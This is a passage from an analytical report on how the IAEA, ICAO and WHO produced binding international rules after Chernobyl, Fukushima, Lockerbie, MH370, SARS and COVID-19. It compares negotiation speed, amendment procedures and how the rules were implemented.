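| Damage caused by helpers | The requesting state takes over claims against them | The same in principle, with a right to opt out |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, with a right to opt out |
| Joint emergency planning | Shared exercises, consistent planning zones, evacuation across borders | Left to separate agreements between states |

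The guidelines saved time on technical and administrative questions. In 1986, negotiators did not have to work out from scratch what a useful warning contains or who directs a foreign radiation team. Preparing the guidelines had taken almost three years, from the Board's resolution in February 1982 to publication of the notification text in January 1985, though the expert meetings were short. This is fairly strong evidence that having the guidelines shortened the negotiations.

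The guidelines did not make the conventions inevitable. The Austrian delegate said that turning one into the other had taken considerable political will, and he was disappointed that the compromise was at a "comparatively low level". The drafters had dropped some of the most practical parts. The 1985 guidelines tied notification to a plant's own emergency plan. If a plant alerted the off-site authorities and its emergency planning zone crossed the border, the neighbouring country should be told at once. The convention has no such automatic trigger. Argentina wanted technical committees to continue work on the recommendations the treaty had left out. Iran proposed mentioning advance response planning in the article on agreements between neighbours, but withdrew the proposal after the United States objected.

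### What a state must report

The Early Notification Convention requires a state where a nuclear accident happens to notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, the countries that may be affected. This first message gives the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact location. The state must then promptly supply any further information it has on the items in the table, update it as the emergency develops, and answer questions from affected parties as far as reasonably practicable.

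The IAEA forwards the first warning to any country that may be affected, even one that has neither joined the agency nor accepted the convention. Only IAEA members and parties to the convention can ask it for the detailed information that follows. Argentina's delegate pointed out that a country outside both groups might therefore learn that radiation was coming without getting the data it needed to protect its population.

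The duty covers accidents at any nuclear reactor, including military ones, and at fuel and waste facilities. It also applies to the transport of nuclear fuel, to radioactive materials used in medicine, industry and research, and to those that generate power in spacecraft. An accident counts only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and the release could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The convention does not define that phrase, so the government responsible for the accident is the first to judge whether it applies.

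Switzerland wanted a more objective test, under which a country would have to warn others whenever it took emergency measures to protect its own population. Suppose a reactor near a border releases radioactive gas while the wind is blowing inland, and the government tells residents to stay indoors. The Swiss test would require it to notify its neighbours, who could prepare in case the wind changed. The adopted text would let it say nothing if it decided that no significant release was likely to cross the border. The Netherlands said it would read the convention as including the Swiss test anyway. Italy refused to join the consensus on the treaty's scope because it thought the threshold was too high for an early warning. European governments had applied the same international radiation limits in very different ways after Chernobyl, which gave countries reason to worry about an undefined threshold.

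### The dispute over nuclear weapons

The experts argued longest about whether the treaty should cover accidents with nuclear weapons and radiation from weapons tests. Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed covering every nuclear accident that could affect other countries. At the start of the talks, three of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states also favoured the broadest coverage, according to Australia's delegate. The United States did not, arguing that reactors and fuel facilities posed by far the greatest risk and citing national security. Until the day before the final session, its delegate had instructions to oppose any reference to weapons, even an implicit one.

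India's delegate argued that if nuclear weapons were too well protected to have accidents, as some claimed, there was no reason to leave them out, because the nuclear-weapon states would have virtually nothing to report.

The chairman, a Dutch ambassador, found a compromise on the last day. Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents that the main duty does not cover. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and China indicated that they were prepared to report weapons accidents with consequences abroad, and France said it would have preferred to make such reports compulsory for all states. Japan hoped that states would treat Article 3 as a legal obligation, although the word "may" does not create one. India called the result "flawed by congenital defects" but decided not to block it.

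This compromise allowed the experts to finish on time, within four weeks. They left their hardest disagreement unresolved and took the disputed subject out of the binding part of the treaty.

### Reservations and the matter of compensation

The experts included no general article on reservations, but let states opt out of particular provisions. Under both conventions, a government can declare that it does not accept compulsory arbitration or the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Some states did this when they signed, according to the legal scholar Moser in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency collection. Indonesia had announced during the talks that it would. A state can also reject the Assistance Convention's rules on immunities for foreign personnel and on claims for damage. France said that governments implicitly kept the right to withhold information that could endanger national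 security.

A state that has opted out of the dispute procedures and fails to warn its neighbours has still broken the treaty, but the other parties cannot use the convention to take it to court. The convention provides no means of enforcing the obligation beyond the embarrassment of being found out, though a release of radiation is quite likely to be detected.

Governments also left out compensation. Luxembourg's delegate found it unacceptable that a country that caused an accident could help a victim and then ask to be paid for the help. He thought his government was very unlikely to sign the Assistance Convention. Separate treaties covered liability for nuclear damage, but many countries had not joined them. In January 1989, two thirds of the world's 414 nuclear power plants, including all 56 in the Soviet Union, were in countries that those treaties did not cover.

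Belgium and the United States stressed that the 1986 conventions required no additional resources for the IAEA, and Brazil was pleased that they had no financial implications. Governments with nuclear industries also had something to gain. Italy's delegate said it would be difficult to keep developing nuclear power without public support, and Indonesia's delegate hoped the treaties would restore confidence in it. By Downs and his co-authors' measure of depth, these were shallow agreements. They were still useful, because the failure to warn had left Sweden to discover the accident for itself.

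### Why reactor safety took eight years

A duty to report accidents does not prevent them. Before Chernobyl, there were few binding international rules on how to build or run a reactor, although ships and aircraft had been under such rules for decades. A paper by three IAEA lawyers in the same collection attributes the difference partly to the fact that a power plant stays in one country while ships and aircraft travel between countries. Chernobyl weakened that argument by spreading contamination into other countries.

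Even so, governments did not start work on a safety treaty for another five years. In 1990 the members of the European Community proposed an IAEA conference on the future of nuclear safety, and at the conference in 1991 Germany's environment minister proposed a convention. A group of about 100 experts from 45 countries then met seven times over two years. A diplomatic conference of 84 states adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996, more than ten years after the accident.

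In the safety negotiations, the experts again had an existing text to work from, a set of basic principles that the IAEA had developed for national regulators. But a draft is useful once governments roughly agree on what they want, and these governments did not. It is therefore hard to attribute the speed of the 1986 negotiations to the guidelines alone.

In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency collection, Jankowitsch-Prevor, who was secretary to the expert group, describes the disagreement. One camp, mainly European countries with few or no nuclear plants, wanted a treaty covering the whole fuel cycle, including research reactors and waste, with detailed standards in protocols. Some also wanted compulsory safety controls by the IAEA. Regulators and technical experts from countries with large nuclear programmes preferred a single text of general principles limited to power plants. These countries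 largely got their way, though the preamble included a promise of a later treaty on waste, which governments adopted in 1997.

The convention requires each party to have nuclear safety laws, a licensing system and a regulator that is effectively separate from bodies promoting nuclear power. Operators have to assess the risks of a site, train their staff and prepare for emergencies. The drafters had Soviet-designed reactors in mind when they wrote the rules for older plants, which require governments to ensure that all "reasonably practicable" improvements are made urgently. If a plant can't be upgraded, the government should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, but it may consider energy supply and the social and economic effects when choosing the date.

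To check compliance, the convention uses peer review:

1. Each party writes a report on what it has done to meet every obligation.
2. It submits the report before a review meeting, which takes place at least every three years.
3. The other parties discuss the report, often in smaller groups, and can ask for clarification.
4. The party then decides what to change, with the next report and the next meeting as the main pressure to follow through.

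The convention gives no inspector the power to order a reactor to close, and parties that disagree about its meaning only have to consult each other. Discussions at the meeting are confidential, which may encourage frankness but also reduces the pressure outsiders can apply.

The experts chose this system because they wanted to verify compliance while leaving national governments responsible for safety. They argued that a country's interest in avoiding accidents, reinforced by criticism from other countries with reactors, would work better than outside control. The argument has some merit, since an accident anywhere damages public trust in nuclear power everywhere. The argument is weaker where a regulator is close to the industry, or where an improvement is expensive and the danger seems remote.

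The rules on entry into force reflect the same design. The notification treaty needed only three states, because a warning is valuable even if few countries have promised to give one. The safety convention needed 22 ratifications, including 17 from states with a working reactor, because peer review would have been of little use if most of the peers had not joined.

### Fukushima and the Action Plan

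On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off northeastern Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still needed cooling. Tsunami waves as high as 15 metres then flooded the site and disabled all but one of its emergency diesel generators. Cooling failed at Unit 1 within hours, at Unit 3 within 36 hours and at Unit 2 after 71 hours, according to Burns's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2012). The fuel in all three reactors was damaged, and the government ordered evacuations as far as 30 kilometres away.

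The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety used a review meeting already scheduled for April 2011 to discuss the Fukushima accident, and called an extraordinary meeting for August 2012. In September 2011 the IAEA's members endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. It called for governments to reassess their plants against extreme natural events, for stronger peer reviews of regulators and for wider membership of the liability treaties. A standing organization had again helped governments respond quickly, this time within six months, but the plan was not legally binding.

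Burns, a former general counsel of the US nuclear regulator, thought this response modest but pragmatic. He thought Fukushima showed a need to take the existing principles of nuclear safety more seriously, not a gap in them. In *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, Čavoški (2013) argues instead that Japan had failed to comply with the convention, because its regulator lacked independence and nobody had properly evaluated the dangers of the site. An IAEA mission had also found that the tsunami hazard had been underestimated at several Japanese sites. Čavoški recommends stronger monitoring and amendments to the safety rules.

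Both think that suitable principles already existed in 2011, but they disagree on whether governments would follow those principles without stronger legal pressure. The record of peer review supports Čavoški on this point. Japan was a party to the convention, but the four regular review meetings before the one in April 2011 had not corrected the weaknesses at Fukushima. A new rule on reactor design would not necessarily have corrected them either. Stricter monitoring of the existing duties addresses the problem more directly.

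### The Swiss amendment and the Vienna Declaration

The main attempt to write a new binding rule came from Switzerland, which had decided after Fukushima not to replace its reactors when they closed. It proposed adding a paragraph to Article 18 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the article on design and construction. New plants would have to be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination outside the site. Countries would also apply these objectives to existing plants to identify and make appropriate safety improvements.

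At the review meeting in spring 2014, the parties could not agree on the text of the amendment. They voted by the required two-thirds majority to send it to a diplomatic conference, which opened in Vienna on 9 February 2015. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment. American officials argued that ratification would take years and could leave parties under different safety obligations, and that governments could act faster without changing the treaty. Cost was also a problem, because the United States had about 100 operating reactors, many decades old and some similar in design to those at Fukushima. A legal duty to bring old plants closer to the standard for new ones could have required expensive work, or given opponents of nuclear power a basis for demanding it.

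The procedural argument was partly right. The safety convention has no tacit acceptance. If a diplomatic conference can't reach consensus, two thirds of all the parties must vote for an amendment, so absent states count against it. The amendment then enters into force only after three quarters of the parties have ratified it, and only for those that have, according to the text in the IAEA document series. With 75 parties, the number Čavoški gives, adoption would take 50 votes and entry into force 57 ratifications. Nineteen governments could therefore block an amendment by doing nothing, whereas under SOLAS their silence would count as acceptance.

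However, the difficult amendment procedure doesn't fully explain the failure. Governments that wanted the Swiss rule could have adopted it as a separate protocol with a low threshold for entry into force, as they had done with the treaties of 1986. But a protocol would have bound only the countries that joined, and it would have achieved much less without those that operate many of the world's reactors. Opponents had a valid objection that obligations would differ between countries, but they could have prevented this by ratifying.

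The conference adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus on its first day and left the convention unchanged. The declaration says that new plants should be designed to prevent accidents and to avoid early or large radioactive releases. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and timely improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The convention had required reasonably practicable improvements since 1996, so the declaration added little for old reactors. The parties' agreement to cover the declaration's principles in their reports for peer review was more useful.

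In July 2014 the European Union adopted a directive that made a similar objective binding on its members. New plants must be designed to avoid early and large releases, and the same objective guides reasonably practicable improvements to old ones. As with the ferry standard after the Estonia disaster, a regional organization went further than the global one. EU members already had common institutions for adopting and enforcing law, and they did not need American or Russian consent.

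### Why the two accidents led to different results

| Accident | Result | Draft before the accident | Adopted | In force | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Guidelines on assistance and notification | An abandoned 1960s text on assistance | Published January 1984 and January 1985 | Not applicable | No |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Early Notification Convention | Yes, the 1985 guidelines | September 1986 | October 1986 | Yes |
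| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Assistance Convention | Yes, the 1984 guidelines | September 1986 | February 1987 | Yes |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Voluntary safety standards only | June 1994 | October 1996 | Yes |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Action Plan | None known | September 2011 | Not applicable | No |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Vienna Declaration | None known | February 2015 | Not applicable | No |

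Chernobyl and Fukushima both received the highest rating on the scale, but Chernobyl did far more harm across borders. Čavoški cites early figures of 370,000 terabecquerels of radioactivity released at Fukushima, about 7 percent of the 5.2 million released at Chernobyl. Chernobyl contaminated land in many countries, while Fukushima seriously contaminated land only in Japan. Other governments had reason to worry about their own reactors in 2011, but few had to protect their populations from Japan's. In this respect Fukushima was more like Three Mile Island than one would expect from its rating.

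Chernobyl had also exposed an obvious gap in the law. The Swedish delegate noted in 1986 that states would be accepting duties of a kind not found in any earlier multilateral treaty. By 2011 the duty to warn other countries had been in force for more than 24 years, and the safety convention already covered sites, emergency plans and regulators. If an organization has already helped to write the necessary rules, the next disaster may produce no new treaty because none is needed. Counting new treaties could therefore make a field with a successful organization look less responsive than a field that has no rules yet.

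The lack of a ready draft in March 2011 matters less to the comparison with Chernobyl than it first appears. The Swiss amendment was only a paragraph long, and the conference had it well in advance. Governments rejected it because of its content and the process for ratifying it. More preparation might have produced better wording, but it probably would not have won American or Russian support for a binding duty to improve old reactors.

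Cost and the interests of the main nuclear states explain more. By 1986 the United States had wanted a notification treaty for years, and the Soviet Union needed to repair its reputation. Both could accept a duty that applied only after a serious accident and required little more than communication. They protected their weapons programmes by excluding them from the treaty. The Swiss amendment would have applied all the time to plants those governments already had, and its benefits were uncertain and mostly in the future.

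After Chernobyl, governments negotiated a notification treaty and a nuclear safety convention through the IAEA, with largely the same members. They agreed on the notification treaty in five months. The safety convention took eight years, and even then governments accepted only general duties, with peer review and no outside inspectors. Since both treaties responded to the same accident, its severity alone can't explain the difference. The accident was severe enough to produce rapid agreement, but only on a rule that placed little burden on governments.

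Fukushima, like Three Mile Island, shows that the IAEA's existence was not enough to produce a binding rule. Whether the IAEA was necessary is harder to determine, because it existed at the time of all these accidents. Neighbouring countries in Europe had already concluded some bilateral notification agreements before 1986, so governments could make binding nuclear rules by other means, but those agreements did not oblige the Soviet Union to warn Sweden. The strongest evidence shows only that the IAEA helped governments reach agreement once Chernobyl had made them willing. They could use clauses that its experts had written two and three years earlier, and they spent much of their four weeks in Vienna arguing about nuclear weapons, the one subject those clauses had not settled.

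## Civil aviation: ICAO after the Lockerbie bombing and the loss of flight MH370

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has 193 member states and two main ways of making binding rules. It can host negotiations on a new treaty, as it did after a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, on 21 December 1988. Its Council can also amend the technical annexes to ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, as it did after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014. Governments do not have to ratify changes to an annex, but the most demanding rule that followed MH370 took longer to become compulsory than the Lockerbie treaty took to enter into force.

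### How the Council makes a standard

Article 37 of the Chicago Convention (ICAO, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 2000) lists the subjects on which ICAO can set standards. They include airworthiness, crew licences, air traffic control, aircraft in distress and other matters that concern the safety, regularity or efficiency of air navigation. The standards are made by the Council, a group of 36 governments that the full membership elects every three years.

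1. Expert panels prepare a draft, and ICAO consults its members.
2. Under Article 90, two thirds of the Council must vote for the text, which means 24 of the 36 governments.
3. ICAO sends the text to every member. It becomes effective after three months, or a longer period if the Council chooses, unless a majority of members disapprove. With 193 members, that takes 97 objections.
4. Under Article 38, a state that does not intend to comply fully must notify ICAO of the difference. For an amendment, it has 60 days.
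5. The standard starts to apply on a later date that the Council has set, so that airlines and manufacturers have time to prepare.

This procedure resembles tacit acceptance at the IMO but is harder to block, because a majority of governments must object rather than a third. Unlike the IMO's procedure, it gives most governments no vote on adoption.

A state can depart from a standard without breaking the convention only if it tells ICAO that its practice differs. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* explains that Article 38 does not require states to report differences from the annexes' recommended practices. In practice, the 60-day limit for declaring differences is less strict than the WHO's deadline for rejecting a regulation. In December 2024, ICAO was still reminding governments to declare their differences from a standard it had first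 adopted in 2016.

Governments still have a practical reason to comply. A country can refuse to recognize another country's airworthiness certificates if they don't meet ICAO's minimum standards. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, warns in *ICAO Global Aeronautical Distress & Safety System (GADSS) and Autonomous Distress Tracking* that countries along a route could restrict flights by aircraft that don't meet a standard. This link between standards and market access is one reason some proposals for certifying AI developers use ICAO as a model.

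The annex procedure cannot change the Chicago Convention itself, and amending it can take years. In 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, members adopted Article 3 bis, which bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It entered into force only in 1998. In October 2016 members agreed to a smaller change, enlarging the Council from 36 seats to 40, but Ecuador supplied the last of the 128 ratifications needed only on 12 June 2026, according to ATC News' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026).

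### Lockerbie and the marking of explosives

The Lockerbie bomb killed all 259 people on the aircraft and 11 on the ground. The bombers had hidden a few hundred grams of plastic explosive in a radio-cassette player inside a suitcase. ICAO already had an annex on aviation security, which could set standards for how airports screen baggage. But the Council could not use it to regulate what manufacturers put in plastic explosives or what armies did with their stocks, so binding rules on those subjects required a treaty.

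Within months of the Lockerbie bombing, ICAO began work on an international system for marking plastic explosives. On 14 June 1989 the UN Security Council, in Resolution 635, urged it to intensify that work. ICAO's Legal Committee, a standing group of government lawyers, drafted the treaty in the spring of 1990. A diplomatic conference in Montreal adopted the Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection on 1 March 1991, 26 months after the bombing.

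Plastic explosives are hard to find because their main ingredients, such as RDX and PETN, barely evaporate at room temperature, leaving little vapour for a dog or a detector to pick up. They can also be moulded to look like part of an ordinary object, so an X-ray operator can miss them. Manufacturers mark the explosives by mixing in a small amount of a more volatile chemical, which slowly escapes as vapour. A detector set to recognize that chemical can then find the explosive inside luggage.

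The lawyers lacked the expertise to choose a chemical marker, and ICAO's usual experts knew about aircraft and airports, so the Council set up a group of explosives specialists from member states. A marker must keep giving off enough vapour to be detected for years. It must be uncommon in ordinary luggage, or it will cause constant false alarms. It must also leave the explosive safe to handle and as effective as before, or armies and mining companies won't accept it. The treaty's original technical annex listed four suitable chemicals, with minimum concentrations ranging from 0.1 percent by mass for DMNB to 0.5 percent.

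Parties to the convention must ban the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives and stop them from moving in or out of their territory. They have three years from the treaty's entry into force to use up, mark or destroy civilian stocks, and 15 years for most military and police stocks. The convention exempts small quantities used in research and explosives already built into military devices.

The treaty includes a fast amendment procedure because detection technology changes. A commission of 15 to 19 explosives experts can recommend changes to the list of chemicals. If the ICAO Council proposes a change and fewer than five parties object within 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days later for all parties that did not object.

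The treaty itself had to be ratified by 35 states, at least five of them producers of plastic explosives. The nuclear safety convention similarly required a minimum number of states with reactors. The treaty entered into force on 21 June 1998, nine and a half years after the bombing. There is little sign that governments had turned against the idea. Ratification was slow partly because each country had to make the manufacture and possession of unmarked explosives an offence under its own law. The United States, whose citizens made up most of the dead, did not pass the law it needed to apply the treaty until 1996.

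Semtex, the Czechoslovak explosive that investigators identified in the Lockerbie bomb, contained a marker by 1991, according to its manufacturer. The treaty therefore influenced at least one important producer seven years before it became binding.

ICAO clearly helped by providing a legal committee, a forum and a way to bring in chemists, but governments might have succeeded without it. The UN General Assembly also writes treaties on terrorism, including a 1997 treaty on terrorist bombings. The Security Council could have sent the problem to the Assembly, though aviation specialists would probably have played a smaller part.

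### MH370 and the 15-minute standard

MH370 vanished with 239 people on board, and two weeks later searches by more than two dozen countries had found almost nothing, according to Payload Asia. It was the second such case in five years. ICAO's *Global Aeronautical Distress and Safety System (GADSS), Autonomous Distress Tracking (ADT)* (Welton, 2024) lists both MH370 and Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, as reasons for better tracking.

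Searchers needed almost two years to find the Air France wreck. During the investigation, French accident investigators recommended that ICAO study compulsory position reports from airliners, and later that it require aircraft to start transmitting data automatically in an emergency. The Council had made neither compulsory when MH370 disappeared in March 2014. ICAO had had the mandate, the experts and a specific proposal for several years, but it turned the proposal into a rule only after this second disappearance.

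ICAO then moved quickly. Governments and industry met in Montreal on 12 and 13 May 2014, nine weeks after the disappearance, and agreed to make global tracking a priority. IATA led a task force on what airlines could do with their existing equipment, while an ICAO group designed a longer-term system. In November 2015, 20 months after the disappearance, the Council adopted a standard that requires airlines to track large passenger aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes wherever air traffic control does not do so.

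The standard began to apply in November 2018. By then most airliners had satellite communications that could meet it, according to Aviation Week's *ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate*. Airlines had to pay for position reports and monitor them, but few had to install new equipment.

A position report every 15 minutes still leaves a large area to search. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers 120 nautical miles in that time, so a crash just before the next report could be anywhere within about 45,000 square nautical miles. The standard also relies on systems that can lose power or that someone in the cockpit can switch off.

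### The one-minute standard

In March 2016, two years after the disappearance, the Council adopted a second standard to deal with both problems. An aircraft in distress must automatically transmit, at least once a minute, information from which the airline can determine its position. The aim is to locate a crash to within six nautical miles, which gives a search area of about 113 square nautical miles, 400 times smaller than the one in the example.

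ICAO did not prescribe a technology, but Airbus, Boeing, Embraer and Bombardier all chose a new kind of emergency beacon, according to Sindou (2026) in *GADSS and ELT(DT)s*. The new beacon switches on in flight, whereas older ones generally switch on after an impact, when water or wreckage may block the signal. According to Walther (2026) in *ADT Equipage in Aircraft*, software on Airbus aircraft activates the beacon when it detects signs of an emergency, such as an extreme pitch or roll angle, a stall warning, a dangerous rate of descent close to the ground or the loss of all engines. The beacon also activates if it loses contact with the aircraft's electronics. It starts transmitting within five seconds and can run on its own battery for more than six hours.

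The signal goes to satellites of Cospas-Sarsat, an intergovernmental search and rescue programme with 45 participants. The programme alerts rescue centres directly. Since October 2025 it has also sent position data from its whole network to a central ICAO database that airlines and air traffic controllers can consult, according to Cospas-Sarsat (2026).

The Council originally applied the standard to aircraft over 27,000 kilograms that received their first certificate of airworthiness from 1 January 2021. ICAO's *Status of Contracting States' Implementation of Standards Related to Location* (2024) reports that ICAO postponed this date twice. In 2019, after a survey of whether industry was ready, ICAO moved it to 2023. After the pandemic disrupted manufacturing, ICAO applied the standard to aircraft certified from 1 January 2024 and gave them until 1 January 2025 to carry the equipment. Governments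 were also behind. An IATA spokesman told Aviation Today (2020) that a recent survey had found no country with specific regulations on distress tracking.

The 2025 date formally stayed in place, but a few days beforehand ICAO reported that some manufacturers could not fully comply because of delays in certifying the equipment, and that governments were granting exemptions. IATA estimated that the number of non-compliant aircraft in service could peak at around 750 during 2025. The first Boeing 737 with the new beacon entered service only in May 2025, according to *ELT 5000* (2026) by ACR Electronics, the beacon's maker.

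European regulators coordinated their exemptions and planned to end them by 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they agreed that exemptions for the Boeing 777 freighter and the Gulfstream G650 business jet could run until 31 December, according to Transport Malta's *Autonomous Distress Tracking (ADT)* (2026). The United States used Article 38 instead. It declared that it would track aircraft by radar and by ADS-B, a system in which an aircraft broadcasts its position every few seconds. IATA considers satellite reception of these broadcasts a robust stopgap. Satellite reception would help in many accidents, but ADS-B depends on the aircraft's transponder, and MH370's transponder stopped about 40 minutes after take-off.

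### How many aircraft carry the beacon

Airbus had delivered 1,385 aircraft with the beacon by the end of 2025, including some from 2023 that the standard does not cover. Boeing installs beacons made by ACR, which estimates that they fly a combined 7,500 hours or so a day. That would mean roughly 750 aircraft if each flies ten hours a day. Well over 2,000 of the world's more than 25,000 airliners therefore probably carried a distress-tracking beacon by mid-2026.

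The share will grow slowly because the standard exempts older aircraft, and an airliner can stay in service for 25 to 30 years. The Boeing 777 that disappeared as MH370 dated from 2002, so its airline would not have to install the beacon if the plane were still flying.

An alert is also useful only if whoever receives it knows how to respond. ICAO's *Asia/Pacific Regional Implementation for Autonomous Distress Tracking* (2026) reports a survey of civil aviation administrations in the region where MH370 was lost. Only 17 of the 44 surveyed replied. Twelve of them had regulations on the standard, and eight had procedures for responding to an alert from the new beacons. On average, the respondents had completed 61 percent of the 25 steps in the survey, up from 48 percent a year earlier. The administrations that did not reply may well be further behind.

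Those that do respond receive many false alarms. The designers intended each beacon to transmit by mistake less than once in its 12-year working life. By the end of 2025 satellites had detected 3,550 transmissions from Airbus's beacons, more than two for every aircraft delivered. Most of the unintended ones began on the ground, often because of a software error in detecting whether the aircraft was flying or a mistake during maintenance. The American mission control centre received 6,054 notifications between January 2025 and June 2026, about 11 a day, according to the United States' *Effort to Reduce ELT(DT) False Notifications* (2026). Airbus has improved the software on its A350 and plans similar changes for other models, so the problem may be temporary.

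### Law and industry as causes of delay

| Disaster | Rule | Proposal before the disaster | Adopted | In force or applied | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockerbie, December 1988 | Plastic explosives convention | None known | March 1991 | June 1998 | Yes, for states that ratify |
| MH370, March 2014 | 15-minute tracking | Yes, French recommendation after Air France 447 | November 2015 | November 2018 | Yes, unless a state declares a difference |
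| MH370, March 2014 | One-minute distress tracking | Yes, French recommendation after Air France 447 | March 2016 | January 2025 | Yes, unless a state declares a difference |

Governments took 26 months to adopt the treaty and 20 and 24 months to adopt the two standards, so the choice between a treaty and a standard made little difference to the speed of adoption. Ratification of the treaty then took more than seven years. For the one-minute standard, the delay after adoption was almost nine years, but legal procedure accounted for only eight months of it. The amendment containing the standard became formally applicable on 10 November 2016, and the rest of the delay came from the dates the Council chose for equipment and its decisions to postpone them.

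ICAO adopted both tracking standards after the same disaster and through the same procedure, but only the one that airlines could meet with existing equipment applied on time, three years after adoption. The other, which required a new device, new software and a certificate for each aircraft type, missed two deadlines, and some manufacturers missed the third. The pandemic explains part of the delay, but ICAO had postponed the standard once before COVID-19 appeared.

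IATA blames the way ICAO sets its dates. In *Implementation of New Mandates in Aircraft Operation* (2025), a paper for the ICAO Assembly, it argues that ICAO chose them confident that equipment would be available, without properly analysing supply chains or how mature the technology was. Designing and certifying a commercial aircraft takes at least five to ten years. IATA asked for a mechanism to set realistic dates and adjust them after shocks such as a pandemic. In *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*, the United States had already raised the related problem that changing a published date requires another amendment.

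Airlines have an interest in later deadlines, and an early date can push manufacturers to start work. Airbus was delivering aircraft with the beacon from April 2023, before the rules required it. But the exemptions of 2025 support IATA's main point. Regulators were not going to ground hundreds of new aircraft for lacking a device that their owners could not yet buy, and the owners could not speed up its certification.

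## Epidemics: the WHO's fast and slow routes after SARS and COVID-19

After COVID-19, the WHO's members used both of the organization's law-making powers. They amended the International Health Regulations, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. They also adopted a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which was still not open for signature in late 2026.

Under Article 19 of the WHO constitution, the World Health Assembly adopts treaties by a two-thirds vote, and each member then decides whether to ratify. Articles 21 and 22 provide a faster route, through regulations that bind members unless they opt out. These regulations can cover procedures against the spread of disease, names for diseases and causes of death, diagnostic standards, and the quality, labelling and advertising of medicines in international trade. Members have used this power only for the first two purposes.

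A treaty can take effect sooner than regulations. The WHO's first treaty, the tobacco convention of May 2003, entered into force after 21 months, while the revised Health Regulations of 2005 took almost 25. But the tobacco convention needed only 40 ratifications and bound only the states that had ratified it, whereas the Regulations bound nearly every country within a few months of taking effect.

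### SARS and the 2005 Regulations

Governments began making treaties on cholera and plague in the 1890s. In 1951 the World Health Assembly combined them into one set of regulations, which it renamed the International Health Regulations in 1969. The regulations were meant to give the greatest possible protection against disease with the least interference in world traffic, according to the American Society of International Law's briefing *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*.

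By the 1990s, countries had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. David Heymann, who led the WHO's work on communicable diseases during SARS, recalled in *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* (2022) that some governments did not report even these, partly because they feared trade and travel restrictions. In 1995 the Assembly asked for a revision. WHO staff first tried to replace the three diseases with a list of symptoms, such as severe respiratory illness, but a trial showed that this was a poor basis for international reporting. By 2002 they were proposing a duty to report any "public health emergency of international concern", whatever its cause. They had also set up a network of institutions that could detect outbreaks and send experts to help. But after seven years of work, members had not adopted a new text.

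SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, began spreading in southern China in November 2002. China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003, and the existing Regulations did not require it to, because SARS was not on their list of notifiable diseases. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. By July the disease had infected about 8,000 people in more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800.

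The Assembly met in May 2003, during the outbreak. It asked the Director-General, the head of the WHO's secretariat, to take account of reports from unofficial sources and to alert other countries to serious threats after informing the government concerned. It also created a working group open to all members to complete the revision. Members adopted the new Regulations on 23 May 2005, 26 months after the global alert, and the Regulations entered into force on 15 June 2007. No member rejected them, although the United States entered a reservation about its federal system.

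The 2005 Regulations require each country to have an office that reports possible international emergencies to the WHO within 24 hours, as *The New International Health Regulations and the Federalism Dilemma* explains. The WHO can also gather information from sources other than governments. If doctors in a city describe an unusual pneumonia online and their government has reported nothing, the WHO can ask the government to confirm or deny the outbreak. ASIL's *International Health Regulations* links this stronger authority directly to the secrecy around the early SARS cases.

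The wide scope of the new rules therefore predated SARS. The outbreak had a clearer effect on the content by increasing governments' support for letting the WHO act on information that a member had not supplied. Many might otherwise have resisted this power as an intrusion. SARS also sped up the negotiations. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* credits the outbreak with pushing members into action, although bird flu was spreading in Asia by 2004 and gave them another reason to finish.

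For almost eight years before SARS, the WHO had a mandate, expert staff, a fast procedure and a request from its own members, but it produced no binding text. In aviation, ICAO likewise did not act on the French tracking proposals until a second airliner had vanished. The WHO's preparation was still useful, because the working group of 2003 could start from a concept that staff had already tested against an alternative.

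Reporting an outbreak costs a government little, apart from the trade and tourism it may lose. The 2005 Regulations also required countries to build laboratories and surveillance systems within five years of entry into force, which was much more expensive. The opt-out procedure made this requirement binding almost everywhere, but the Regulations provided no formula for rich countries to contribute to the cost. ASIL's briefing calls the duty to help poorer countries an unfunded mandate. Most countries missed the original 2012 deadline.

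### Two negotiations after COVID-19

The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. At a special session in December 2021, the Assembly opened negotiations on a pandemic treaty, an idea the European Union had championed. The United States was openly hostile to a new treaty and in January 2022 proposed a broad package of amendments to the Regulations instead.

In May 2022 members could agree only to shorten the timetable for future amendments. These would take effect after 12 months instead of 24, and governments would have ten months instead of 18 to reject them. The change had to follow the old timetable, so it entered into force only on 31 May 2024. At the May 2022 meeting the Assembly also opened a wider round of amendments, for which governments submitted more than 300 proposals. It adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024.

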